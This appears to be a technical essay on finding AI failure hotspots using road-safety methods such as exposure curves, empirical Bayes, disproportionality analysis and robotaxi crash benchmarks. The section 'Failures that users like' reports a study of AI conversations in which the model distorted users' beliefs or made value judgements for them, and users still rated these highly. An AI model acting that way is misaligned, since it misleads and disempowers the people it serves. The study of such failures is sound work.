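Labelling outputs at one site and using the results everywhere saves money, but it can distort comparisons between sites. Correcting site B's failure rate with site A's specificity gives 1.2%, which makes B look twelve times as bad as A, up from twice as bad before correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two models' accuracy on exam questions. With shared labels, the corrected estimate ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, separately for each group. If it is small, the correction magnifies every error in the labels, and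 if it differs between groups, they shouldn't share labels.

So each site needs its own sample, and for rare failures that sample has to be very large. Five hundred random outputs from site A would contain about five false alarms, give or take two. That uncertainty alone shifts the corrected rate by about half a percentage point, five times the true rate. The same sample would probably contain one real failure or none, so it can't be used to measure sensitivity.

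Published corrections have produced impossible or imprecise estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a correction based on human review lowered the estimated rate of every type of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police logs, but left wide intervals for the rarer types. Crayton tried to correct one difference with 48 labels per prompt and got an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points.

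Checking the flags takes much less work. Site A has 1,089 flags. If a person reads 200 at random and finds about 17 real failures, the estimate for the site is 90 flagged failures, give or take about 21. Reading 200 flags at site B gives an estimate of 90, give or take 30. These estimates are accurate enough to show that B is not a hotspot. Checking flags doesn't find the failures that the grader missed, so the comparison still assumes that the grader is roughly equally sensitive at both sites. The method is also useless where the grader flags nothing. An operator can test sensitivity by planting known failures of each kind at each site, although planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones.

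At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the formula only once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. When a measured rate jumps, staff repeat the labelling and send the most influential flags to experts before treating the rise as real. Both rules would suit a hotspot search, as long as the operator applies them to each site separately.

### Failures that users like

Ratings and graders can each mislead, as the largest published count of one kind of AI failure by topic shows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". By this they meant that the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. A small model first discarded conversations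 where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these from none to severe on all three measures.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe cases were concentrated in a few topics. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but less than 1% of those about software, the most common topic.

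To check Opus 4.5's grading, a person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same severity as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The check was too small to measure grading error by topic, but the gap between relationships and software is probably still mostly real, since few people ask a coding assistant for relationship advice. The severe rates are much less certain. Severe distortion of reality was flagged in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1% of those Opus 4.5 graded. A 1% false-positive rate at that stage would be enough to produce every case, and 50 labelled conversations can't rule that out. The first filter also loses about 12% of the moderate and severe cases, and may lose more in technical topics because it is designed to discard technical content.

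Sharma and colleagues also ran the grader on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's value judgements or advice, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, so an operator that looked for hotspots in thumbs-down ratings would count these conversations as successes.

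### One failure, many records

Besides broken tools, retries can make one failure leave many records. Users often try again after a bad answer, and three retries make four records. A single source can distort even a very large dataset. Potts and Sudhof found that more than 200,000 of the 3.2 million conversations they sampled from began with the same instruction to play a character in a game's group chat, and probably came from one person's automated agent. Another prompt, which went viral in 2023, made up 16% of their sample. They left both groups out of their main analysis.

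Duplicate records inflate a site's count and make it less stable, which is one source of overdispersion. If 100 recorded failures come from 100 separate events, the monthly count typically varies by about 10. If they come from ten events with ten records each, it varies by about 32, and the site will often look unusually bad or unusually good by chance.

The remedy is to count each event once, as road engineers count a crash once regardless of how many people it injured. An operator could merge a user's near-identical requests within an hour, merge all errors from one tool between the start and end of an outage, and count at most one failure per user per day at each site. The operator should write these rules before comparing sites, and keep the number of merged records as a measure of each event's size.

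Operators should merge records that share a triggering event, but not records that share only a cause. If forty customers independently get wrong answers about Spanish refunds, a single bug may be responsible, but these still count as forty failures, and they are the kind of concentration the operator is looking for. Bug trackers usually merge such reports, which is sensible for a to-do list but makes the failure count too low.

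Some dependence between records will remain under any counting rule. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, accounted for this by recalculating its estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random and keeping all the records from a paper together. An operator could get error margins that account for this dependence by drawing whole users or whole days in the same way, but this wouldn't correct a count inflated by duplicates.

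### When to weight by severity

A plain count gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a deleted database. The Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics reported that the top black spots in large Australian cities were often city-centre junctions with many crashes, most of which caused only slight injuries or vehicle damage. Several states ranked sites by cost instead. Tasmania valued a fatal injury at A$650,000 and a crash with only property damage at A$9,000, so one death counted as much as about 72 property-damage crashes.

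With weights that steep, a single record can decide a site's rank, and whether a crash kills someone is partly luck. Late in the programme, Queensland switched from costing each crash by its outcome to using the average cost of that type of crash. An AI operator could likewise weight an agent's deletion of the wrong folder by the usual harm from such deletions, whether or not a backup existed this time.

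Weighting failures by severity is worth the extra noise when sites differ in their mix of mild and severe failures. If the mix is about the same everywhere, a plain count ranks the sites just as well and is more stable. When a grader assigns the severity, weighting also increases the effect of its mistakes. If each level counts ten times as much as the one below, a mild failure graded as moderate adds ten to the total instead of one. It is safer to keep a separate count for each level, estimate each one, and apply the weights only when ranking the sites.

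## Measuring exposure

Between 1985 and 2009, the yearly number of injury accidents in the UK fell by 30% while traffic grew by 61% (Connors, Maher and colleagues, 2013, *Methodology for fitting and updating predictive accident models with trend*). Accidents per vehicle-kilometre therefore fell by 57%, about twice the fall in the accident count.

Counts of AI failures and comparisons between systems need a denominator for the same reason. Most US crash reports about driver-assistance systems involve Teslas, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

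Vehicle-kilometres are an obvious denominator for roads, but AI systems have no obvious equivalent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure is part of what an evaluation is meant to measure, so analysts shouldn't treat it as a final correction. The choice of denominator matters a lot because failures per user and failures per tool call measure different things and can put different sites at the top of the list.

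### Which denominator to use

Suppose a company's support agent can track orders, issue refunds and book trips. The company wants to know where the agent makes wrong changes to customers' records. The table gives invented figures for one month, with wrong changes per 1,000 units of use in brackets.

| | Order tracking | Refunds | Trip booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Users | 8,000 (5) | 5,000 (12) | 1,000 (90) |
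| Conversations | 10,000 (4) | 6,000 (10) | 3,000 (30) |
| Turns | 20,000 (2) | 12,000 (5) | 30,000 (3) |
| Tool calls | 20,000 (2) | 15,000 (4) | 90,000 (1) |
| Attempted changes | 400 (100) | 5,000 (12) | 9,000 (10) |

Trip booking looks worst by raw count, per user, and per conversation. Refunds look worst per turn (a user's message and the reply to it) and per tool call. But when the agent tries to change a record during order tracking, it gets one change in ten wrong, about eight times the rate for refunds. Almost nobody asks for such a change while tracking an order, so the problem only shows up in the failure rate per attempted change.

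The number of failures per user measures how much trouble a typical customer has, which is useful for deciding whom to warn or compensate. It is a poor guide to where the system is weak, because some customers use the system far more than others. For a chatbot, the conversation is a reasonable default unit of exposure, although conversations can range from a single question to an afternoon of work.

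Turns and tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) measure the volume of output. They suit failures that can happen anywhere in a text, such as false statements. But a model can produce more tokens without doing more work. If an update makes every answer twice as long and the number of failures stays the same, the failure rate per token halves. Agent actions have a similar flaw. An agent that makes thirty tool calls on a job that needs ten will have a third of the failure rate per call with the same number of failures.

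The best denominator for finding a weakness is usually the number of opportunities for that failure. Road researchers have similarly proposed counting events that could turn into an accident, rather than kilometres driven. In the example, the opportunities are easy to count because every attempted change is a tool call in the log. But counting the occasions when a chatbot could have given dangerous medical advice would take another classifier, and its mistakes would distort the denominator just as a grader's mistakes distort the count of failures.

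The failures and the exposure also have to be in matching units. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives an example. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure makes an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. An AI operator makes the same mistake if its grader flags individual turns and it divides by the number of conversations, which makes sites with long conversations look worse than they are.

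### Hauer's objection to simple rates

Dividing accidents by traffic assumes that they rise in proportion, which they often don't. Qin, Ivan and Ravishanker (2004), in *Selecting exposure measures in crash rate prediction for two-lane highway segments*, start from research showing that the relationship is non-linear. In 1995 Hauer proposed using a curve instead of a rate, so that engineers could compare each site with the normal count at its own level of traffic. A common form of the curve is

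$$\text{expected count} = a\,Q^{b}$$

where $Q$ is the amount of use, $a$ sets the overall level and $b$ determines how steeply failures rise with use. If $b$ is 1, failures are proportional to use and a simple rate is fair. Suppose instead that $b$ is 0.7, and that an ordinary AI site with 1,000 conversations a month has two failures.

| Conversations a month | Expected failures at an ordinary site | Failures per 1,000 conversations |
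|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.5 |

A site with ten times the use has about five times the failures, so its failure rate is about half as high. Ranking these sites by rate would put the quietest one first, even though none of them has a local risk factor. Suppose the busiest site instead has an expected count of 75 failures, 50% more than an ordinary site of its size. Its rate would be 0.75 per 1,000, still well under half that of the quietest site.

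Rates at quiet sites also vary more by chance. One extra failure raises the smallest site's rate from 2 to 3 per 1,000 but barely changes the largest site's. Both effects push quiet sites up the list, which helps explain why accident rates are a poor criterion for screening roads.

Real exponents can be closer to 1 than 0.7 is. Connors and colleagues describe a UK model for rural single-carriageway roads in which $b$ is 0.831, so ten times the traffic brings 6.8 times the accidents. They tested the model on newer data from roads carrying between 2,887 and 42,520 vehicles a day. By its formula, the busiest of these roads would have over a third fewer accidents per vehicle than the quietest, over the same length of road. The US Highway Safety Manual also raises traffic volume to a power, according to *Estimating safety performance functions for two-lane rural roads*. The pattern extends to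 bicycles, and Nordback, Marshall and Janson (2014) report that researchers often call it "safety in numbers" in that context.

A single exponent is still an approximation. On the newer data, even after rescaling, the UK model predicted too few accidents on roads with 5,000 to 8,500 vehicles a day and too many on those with 8,500 to 11,000. The exponent also describes differences between roads, not the effect of traffic growth on a single road. Authorities tend to build busy roads to a higher standard, which probably accounts for some of the lower rate.

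### What might bend the curve for AI

Proportionality is a better starting assumption for chatbots than for roads, at least at narrowly defined sites, because people talking to the same chatbot usually can't affect each other's conversations, while cars on the same road can collide. If every conversation at a site has the same probability $p$ of failing, the expected number of failures in $n$ conversations is $np$, so $b$ is exactly 1. But no published study appears to have estimated $b$ for a deployed AI system, and there are several reasons to expect it to differ from 1.

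The mix of tasks is probably the most important factor. Developers are likely to test and tune for the most common kinds of request, so busy categories may have lower failure rates. This would push $b$ below 1 when an operator compares categories. Growth within one category can push $b$ above 1. People who first give a coding agent small bug fixes may later trust it with whole projects, and failures will then grow faster than the number of tasks.

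The most fluent users in Potts and Sudhof's data had more failures, because they took on harder work. Experience could also reduce failures, as users learn how to phrase requests and what to avoid. Experience could therefore bend the curve either way, and sorting by task first should remove some of the effect.

Retries inflate the denominator of the failure rate. If 200 of 1,000 tasks fail and each of those 200 users tries once more, the log contains 1,200 conversations. An operator who merges each retry with the original failure but leaves the retries in the denominator will calculate a failure rate of 17% instead of 20%. The same mistake hardly changes the rate at a site where only 2% of tasks fail, so it understates the failure rate most at the worst sites. The operator should apply the same merging rule to failures and to exposure.

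Shared resources can push $b$ above 1. Heavy traffic may overload a tool and cause timeouts, and agents working on the same files may overwrite each other's changes. Ten agents on one codebase form 45 pairs that could clash, while 100 agents form 4,950. If most failures come from such clashes, $b$ could be close to 2, and a simple rate would make busy sites look worse than quiet ones even when both are equally well run.

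An operator can roughly estimate $b$ as the slope of a plot of the logarithm of failures against the logarithm of use for all its sites. Sites with no failures can't be plotted because zero has no logarithm, so a proper estimate needs the regression used for the baseline model. If the slope is close to 1, simple rates are good enough for a rough comparison of busy sites.

### Incident databases without denominators

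Outsiders rarely have exposure data because public databases leave it out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to get it is through audit data from the organisations that run the systems.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports a count of the AI Incident Database in which Tesla ranked first among deployers with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. These companies' products differ so much in kind and scale that the ranking is no guide to which is most dangerous. Fame also affects the counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

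*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. The pass rates multiply, so if 70% of incidents pass each filter, 12% will reach the database, but if 50% pass each one, fewer than 2% will. Two equally harmful systems could therefore differ more than sevenfold in recorded incidents.

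Counting news reports instead of incidents doesn't help. The AI Incident Database attaches reports to each incident, and its designers expected the number of reports to reflect public interest. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

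California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, which allows a direct check on the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues compared those monthly totals with the database's self-driving incidents and found a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at best, still statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database includes Tesla crashes and incidents in other states. The number of incidents in the database was flat, but the rate fell when Abraham and colleagues divided it by autonomous miles driven in California. They take this as a sign that more driving, rather than worse driving, explains the incidents. That is plausible, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

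When nobody publishes usage data, researchers use substitutes. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, which may track interest in the tools better than the number of fakes people make. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares a broad index of AI incidents with AI usage, and notes that public attention can make the two rise together whether or not more harm occurs. The index also includes accounts that AI companies banned, so better detection can raise it without any increase in harm.

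### Disproportion in place of risk

Drug regulators have worked with the same gap for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but nobody reports the people who took the drug without any trouble. In 1999 the statistician William DuMouchel published the gamma-Poisson shrinker, a method for finding patterns in the reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. It calculates expected counts from the row and column totals of the table of reports, so it needs no usage data.

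Suppose an AI company has 1,000 complaints sorted by kind of request and kind of failure, and 100 of them are about leaked personal data. If leaks were spread evenly, they would make up 10% of the complaints about every kind of request. In general, the expected count for row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{\text{total for row } i \times \text{total for column } j}{\text{grand total}}$$

| Kind of request | All complaints | Leaks recorded | Leaks expected | Recorded ÷ expected | After shrinking |
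|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Health | 400 | 38 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Travel | 90 | 28 | 9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Tax | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Tax has the highest ratio of recorded to expected leaks, but it comes from only four complaints. The shrinking step deals with this. It treats each recorded count $N$ as a Poisson draw around $\lambda E$, where $\lambda$ is the cell's true ratio, and assumes that the true ratios follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. If that distribution has shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$, the average estimate of $\lambda$ given the data is

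$$\frac{N + \alpha}{E + \beta}$$

The table sets both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 2, which pulls every ratio towards 1. The ratio for tax changes a lot because its expected count is small, while the ratio for travel barely changes, so travel ranks first. DuMouchel's full version combines two gamma distributions and estimates their parameters from all the cells in the table, often many thousands. It also uses a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. Analysts commonly look for cells where even the lower end of the plausible range is high.

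A high ratio means that leaks are a larger share of complaints about travel than of complaints in general, not that travel requests are more likely to cause a leak. The table would be the same whether the service handled a thousand travel requests or a million. If one kind of request had every type of failure ten times as often as the others, the ratios in its row would still be near 1, and its higher failure rate would not be visible in the table.

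Fixing one kind of failure can also create a false alarm about another. Suppose that 57 of the travel complaints are about false statements, and a fix removes 29 of them. Leaks now account for 28 of the remaining 61 complaints, and their ratio rises from 3.1 to about 4.5 even though the number of leaks hasn't changed.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, partly because studies of crash rates can only cover companies that publish their mileage. However, a crash type can make up a larger share of the mix even when it happens less often per mile. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, or almost half. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 out of about 1,020 over the same distance, or 17%. A disproportionality analysis would flag rear-end crashes at nearly three times their expected share,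 even though Waymo's cars have 48% fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. Their share is high because the reduction is even larger for other types, such as injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which are 96% less frequent.

### Robotaxis, an AI system with good exposure data

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. To estimate how human drivers would have done over the same distance, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments.

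Waymo's first adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs.

The second is for where the cars drive. If $r_k$ is the human crash rate in district $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the adjusted benchmark is

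$$\sum_k w_k r_k$$

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, so they average 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives four-fifths of its miles in the centre and has 3 crashes per million miles looks 7% worse than that average. But human drivers with the fleet's mix of routes would average 5.2, and the fleet's rate is 42% lower than that. An AI operator comparing its system with human support staff could make the same adjustment by weighting the staff's failure rate on each task by how often the AI does that task.

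The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, made an independent comparison using different methods. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 distinct incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred under manual driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22% of cases. Of the incidents that met this standard, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

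The table lists city figures from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) beside Waymo's own. The last column covers an earlier period and includes all crashes a person would probably report, so the two sets of percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: adjusted human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
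|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. This is reassuring because the two teams handled unreported crashes in completely different ways. Waymo's result also doesn't depend heavily on its correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

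Austin's +4% is not a concern because it is based on so few miles. Collision Repair Mag reports that IIHS had only about 555,000 Waymo miles to study there. At the human average across all four areas, about 4 crashes per million miles, that distance would produce around two crashes.

In San Francisco, IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area and didn't reweight by district. If Waymo's cars did most of their driving in the dense city centre, where human drivers also crash more often, the benchmark would be too low and Waymo would look worse than it should. The difference between injury crashes and all reportable crashes could also explain part of the gap, and the published figures don't separate the two.

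The IIHS result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would have reported. Only a large error in that judgement would change the conclusion, because Waymo would need more than three times as many reportable crashes to match the human rate. But reading every description by hand takes a lot of work, and Teoh and colleagues call it unsustainable as fleets grow.

People also disagree about whom to compare Waymo with. Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard far too low. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can work out their local crash rate. Vehicle age is easier to account for, and it explains little of the difference in injury claims. In an insurance study over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven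 vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

Companies other than Waymo don't publish comparable mileage, which is the worst gap in the evidence. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company. It wants regulators to make companies disclose their miles, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. Even Waymo's mileage comes from the company itself. Lin and colleagues note that access to such data makes a proper comparison possible but also makes transparent methods and independent replication more important.

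Even 271 million miles is too few to measure the rarest outcomes. US drivers have 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have had three or four over that distance, and Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. Waymo also publishes its miles by small map cell, along with the locations of its crashes, so outsiders could search for hotspots within its service areas. But they would again have too few crashes. If they divided about 180 injury crashes among 500 cells, most cells would have none, and a cell's record would be a poor estimate of its risk even with perfect mileage data.

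## Estimating each site's expected failures

A map cell where Waymo's cars have never crashed still has an expected count above zero, and a cell with three crashes probably has an expected count below three. *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990) uses the example of a driver called Smith to explain how to estimate expected counts from recorded ones. Someone who knows only that Smith drove in Ontario in 1984 should estimate 0.0606 accidents a year, the provincial average. They should raise the estimate to 0.0840, the average for that age, if they learn that Smith was 22, and to 0.1152 if they also learn that Smith was a man.

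Smith had no accidents that year, which is a second clue. His record alone would give an estimate of zero, which makes no sense for anyone who drives, while an estimate based only on traits would be the same for a careful driver and a reckless one. The EB estimate combines the two clues, with weights that depend on how much the expected number of failures really differs among sites with the same traits.

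### The baseline model

Averaging the counts of similar sites would give a site's normal count, but there are rarely enough similar sites. The United States had more than 200,000 rail crossings when Hauer was writing. To find a large enough group for one crossing with two trains and 550 cars a day, Hauer still had to include crossings with one train and crossings with up to 1,000 cars.

A regression avoids this problem because it learns the effect of each trait from all the sites at once. Elvik reports that nearly all modern accident models have the same basic form:

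$$\mu = a\,Q^{b}\,e^{c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted count for the period, $aQ^b$ is the exposure curve from the previous section, the $x$s are other traits of the site, and the $c$s are their coefficients. Because the traits are in the exponent, each one multiplies the prediction. In a Norwegian model of deaths per kilometre of national road, $b$ was 0.842, so doubling the traffic raised the prediction by 79%. A speed limit of 70 km/h instead of 50 raised it by 47%, and each extra junction per kilometre raised it by about 9%.

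For an AI system, $Q$ could be the number of conversations or attempted actions. The traits could include the broad topic, language and length of the request, and the number of tools involved. If the coefficient for requests with an attached file were 0.7, the model would predict about twice as many failures for those requests as for others with the same exposure and otherwise the same traits.

Some traits don't belong in the model because they are a response to past failures. Elvik cites Kim and Washington's work on left-turn lanes, which road authorities build at junctions where cars turning left have been crashing. A simple regression therefore associated the lanes with twice as many accidents. When Kim and Washington also modelled which junctions get a lane, they estimated that the lanes reduce accidents by about 15%. AI operators similarly add human review or stricter instructions where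 things have gone wrong. A baseline model that included "has human review" as a trait would predict many failures as normal for the reviewed sites, so a hotspot among them would look ordinary.

### How much similar sites differ

Two sites with identical traits can still have different expected counts. The usual baseline model, a negative binomial regression, assumes that the expected counts of sites with the same prediction $\mu$ have a variance of $\alpha\mu^2$. The number $\alpha$ is the overdispersion parameter. The variance of the recorded counts is then

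$$\text{Var}(y) = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

The first term comes from chance and the second from real differences between sites. If $\alpha$ is 0, every site with the same traits has the same expected count. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, sites' expected counts typically differ from the prediction by about 70%, since the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71.

Statistical software finds $a$, $b$, the $c$s and $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded counts most probable. Hauer describes a rougher method that shows where $\alpha$ comes from:

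1. For each site, square the difference between the recorded count and the prediction.
2. Subtract the prediction, which is the part of the squared difference that chance should produce.
3. Average the remainders over groups of sites with similar predictions.
4. Plot these averages against $\mu^2$ and draw the best line through zero. Its slope is $\alpha$.

Suppose sites with a prediction of 2 failures have an average squared difference of 4 between observed and predicted counts. Chance accounts for 2 of this, and dividing the remaining 2 by $2^2$ gives an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The plot is also a check on the model, since the points should lie near the line if the model fits.

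A better baseline model explains more of the real differences between sites, so it has a lower $\alpha$. In the Norwegian data, chance accounted for 66% of the variation in deaths between road sections, and real differences accounted for the other 34%. Fitting the model reduced $\alpha$ from 7.91 to 2.39, so the model explained about 70% of the real differences.

### Deriving the weighted average

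The EB formula uses the same two assumptions as the simple version of DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker. The first is that the number of failures $y$ at a site with expected count $m$ follows a Poisson distribution. The second is that the expected counts of sites with the same traits follow a gamma distribution, here with mean $\mu$ and variance $\alpha\mu^2$, which correspond to shape $1/\alpha$ and rate $1/(\alpha\mu)$.

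By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible $m$, given the recorded count, is proportional to its probability before the count multiplied by the probability of the count given $m$:

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}e^{-m/(\alpha\mu)} \times m^{y}e^{-m} = m^{1/\alpha + y - 1}\,e^{-m\left(1/(\alpha\mu) + 1\right)}$$

The result is another gamma distribution, with shape $1/\alpha + y$ and rate $1/(\alpha\mu) + 1$. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate. Multiplying the top and bottom by $\alpha\mu$ turns that mean into the road engineers' formula:

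$$\text{EB} = \frac{1/\alpha + y}{1/(\alpha\mu) + 1} = w\mu + (1-w)\,y, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\mu}$$

The variance is the shape divided by the square of the rate, which simplifies to

$$\text{Var}(m \mid y) = (1-w) \times \text{EB}$$

Statisticians call the method "empirical" because $\mu$ and $\alpha$ come from the data on all the sites and not from anyone's prior opinion.

Take two new AI sites in the same month, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for both.

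| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prediction, $\mu$ | 6 | 0.5 |
| Recorded failures, $y$ | 15 | 4 |
| Weight on the baseline, $w$ | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| EB estimate | 12.75 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 0.49 |

Site B recorded eight times its prediction and site A two and a half times, but after the weighting both estimates are a little over twice the prediction. The formula treats the sites so differently because the recorded month adds 1 to the rate in the derivation and the baseline adds $1/(\alpha\mu)$. The baseline therefore counts as much as four months of data at site B but only a third of a month at site A. Site B would need several more months like this one before its record outweighed the baseline.

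EB also makes the estimate more precise, especially at sites with few accidents. One of Hauer's rail crossings had two accidents in five years. That count alone has a standard deviation of 1.4. The baseline model predicted 0.12 accidents, and the EB estimate was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The EB estimate also stays above zero when a site has no recorded accidents. On a road section where Elvik's model predicted 3.73 accidents in eight years and none occurred, the estimate was 1.66.

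### Doing without a model

An operator with no baseline model can treat all its sites as one group. The average recorded count $\bar{y}$ then serves as the prediction for every site. The variance of the counts, $s^2$, includes a chance part equal to $\bar{y}$, so the real differences have a variance of $s^2 - \bar{y}$ and the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\bar{y}}{\bar{y} + (s^2 - \bar{y})} = \frac{\bar{y}}{s^2}$$

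The California road segments in *Illustrating Regression to the Mean* provide a test. Their crash counts have a mean of 0.111 and a variance of about 0.209, so the mean gets a weight of 0.53. Each segment's forecast is then 0.0585 plus 0.47 times its recorded count.

| Crashes on the segment, 1997–1999 | Segments | EB forecast for 2000–2002 | Crashes in 2000–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,941 | 699 | 951 |
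| 1 | 792 | 420 | 343 |
| 2 | 147 | 147 | 149 |
| 3 | 55 | 81 | 84 |
| 4 | 21 | 41 | 41 |
| 5 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| 6 or more | 8 | 29 | 41 |

The forecasts for segments with two, three or four crashes are almost exactly right. Using the recorded counts as forecasts would have given 294, 165 and 84 crashes for these groups. But some of this accuracy is luck, because crashes across the network rose by 14% and the forecasts weren't adjusted for that. Adjusting for it would have raised the forecast for the two-crash group to 168, which is too high.

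The forecast is too low by about a quarter for the zero group and too high for the one-crash group. The general rise accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the zero group. Both errors also appear in Utah, where the total hardly changed. There the method forecasts at most 299 crashes on segments that had none before, but 431 occurred. It forecasts about 420 on segments that had one, but 377 occurred.

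One likely cause is that a few extreme sites have too much influence on the variance. Leaving out the eight worst California segments raises the weight on the mean from 0.53 to 0.61. The forecast for the one-crash group then drops to 362, much closer to the 343 that occurred, but the forecast for the two-crash group falls to 125, which is now too low. No single weight suits a network that mixes quiet lanes with busy highways. A baseline model helps by giving each site its own prediction and weight.

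### Forecasts in Norway and Portugal

Elvik ran a larger test of the same kind, using data from Norway and Portugal. The Norwegian data covered 21,738 one-kilometre sections of national road over two four-year periods. The Portuguese data covered about 3,450 sections of rural road, mostly 250 metres long, over two five-year periods. For each country, Elvik computed EB estimates from the first period and compared them with the accidents in the second. The table shows the summed forecasts from the simpler of Elvik's two baseline models.

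| Accidents on the section in the first period | Recorded, first period | EB forecast | Recorded, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: 0 | 0 | 3,919 | 4,103 |
| Norway: 1 | 4,110 | 2,574 | 2,559 |
| Norway: 2 | 2,476 | 1,461 | 1,547 |
| Norway: 3 or more | 6,219 | 4,656 | 4,401 |
| Portugal: 0 | 0 | 728 | 1,275 |
| Portugal: 1 | 586 | 606 | 600 |
| Portugal: 2 | 670 | 605 | 589 |
| Portugal: 3 or more | 2,200 | 1,809 | 1,283 |

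In Norway, the forecasts were close in every group. For sections with exactly five accidents, EB forecast 555 accidents, and 556 occurred. The baseline model made the forecasts much more accurate in the large groups. For sections that had recorded one accident, EB with the model forecast 2,574 accidents, and 2,559 occurred. Two versions of EB without a model forecast 3,423 and 3,659. A more refined model did no better than the simple one.

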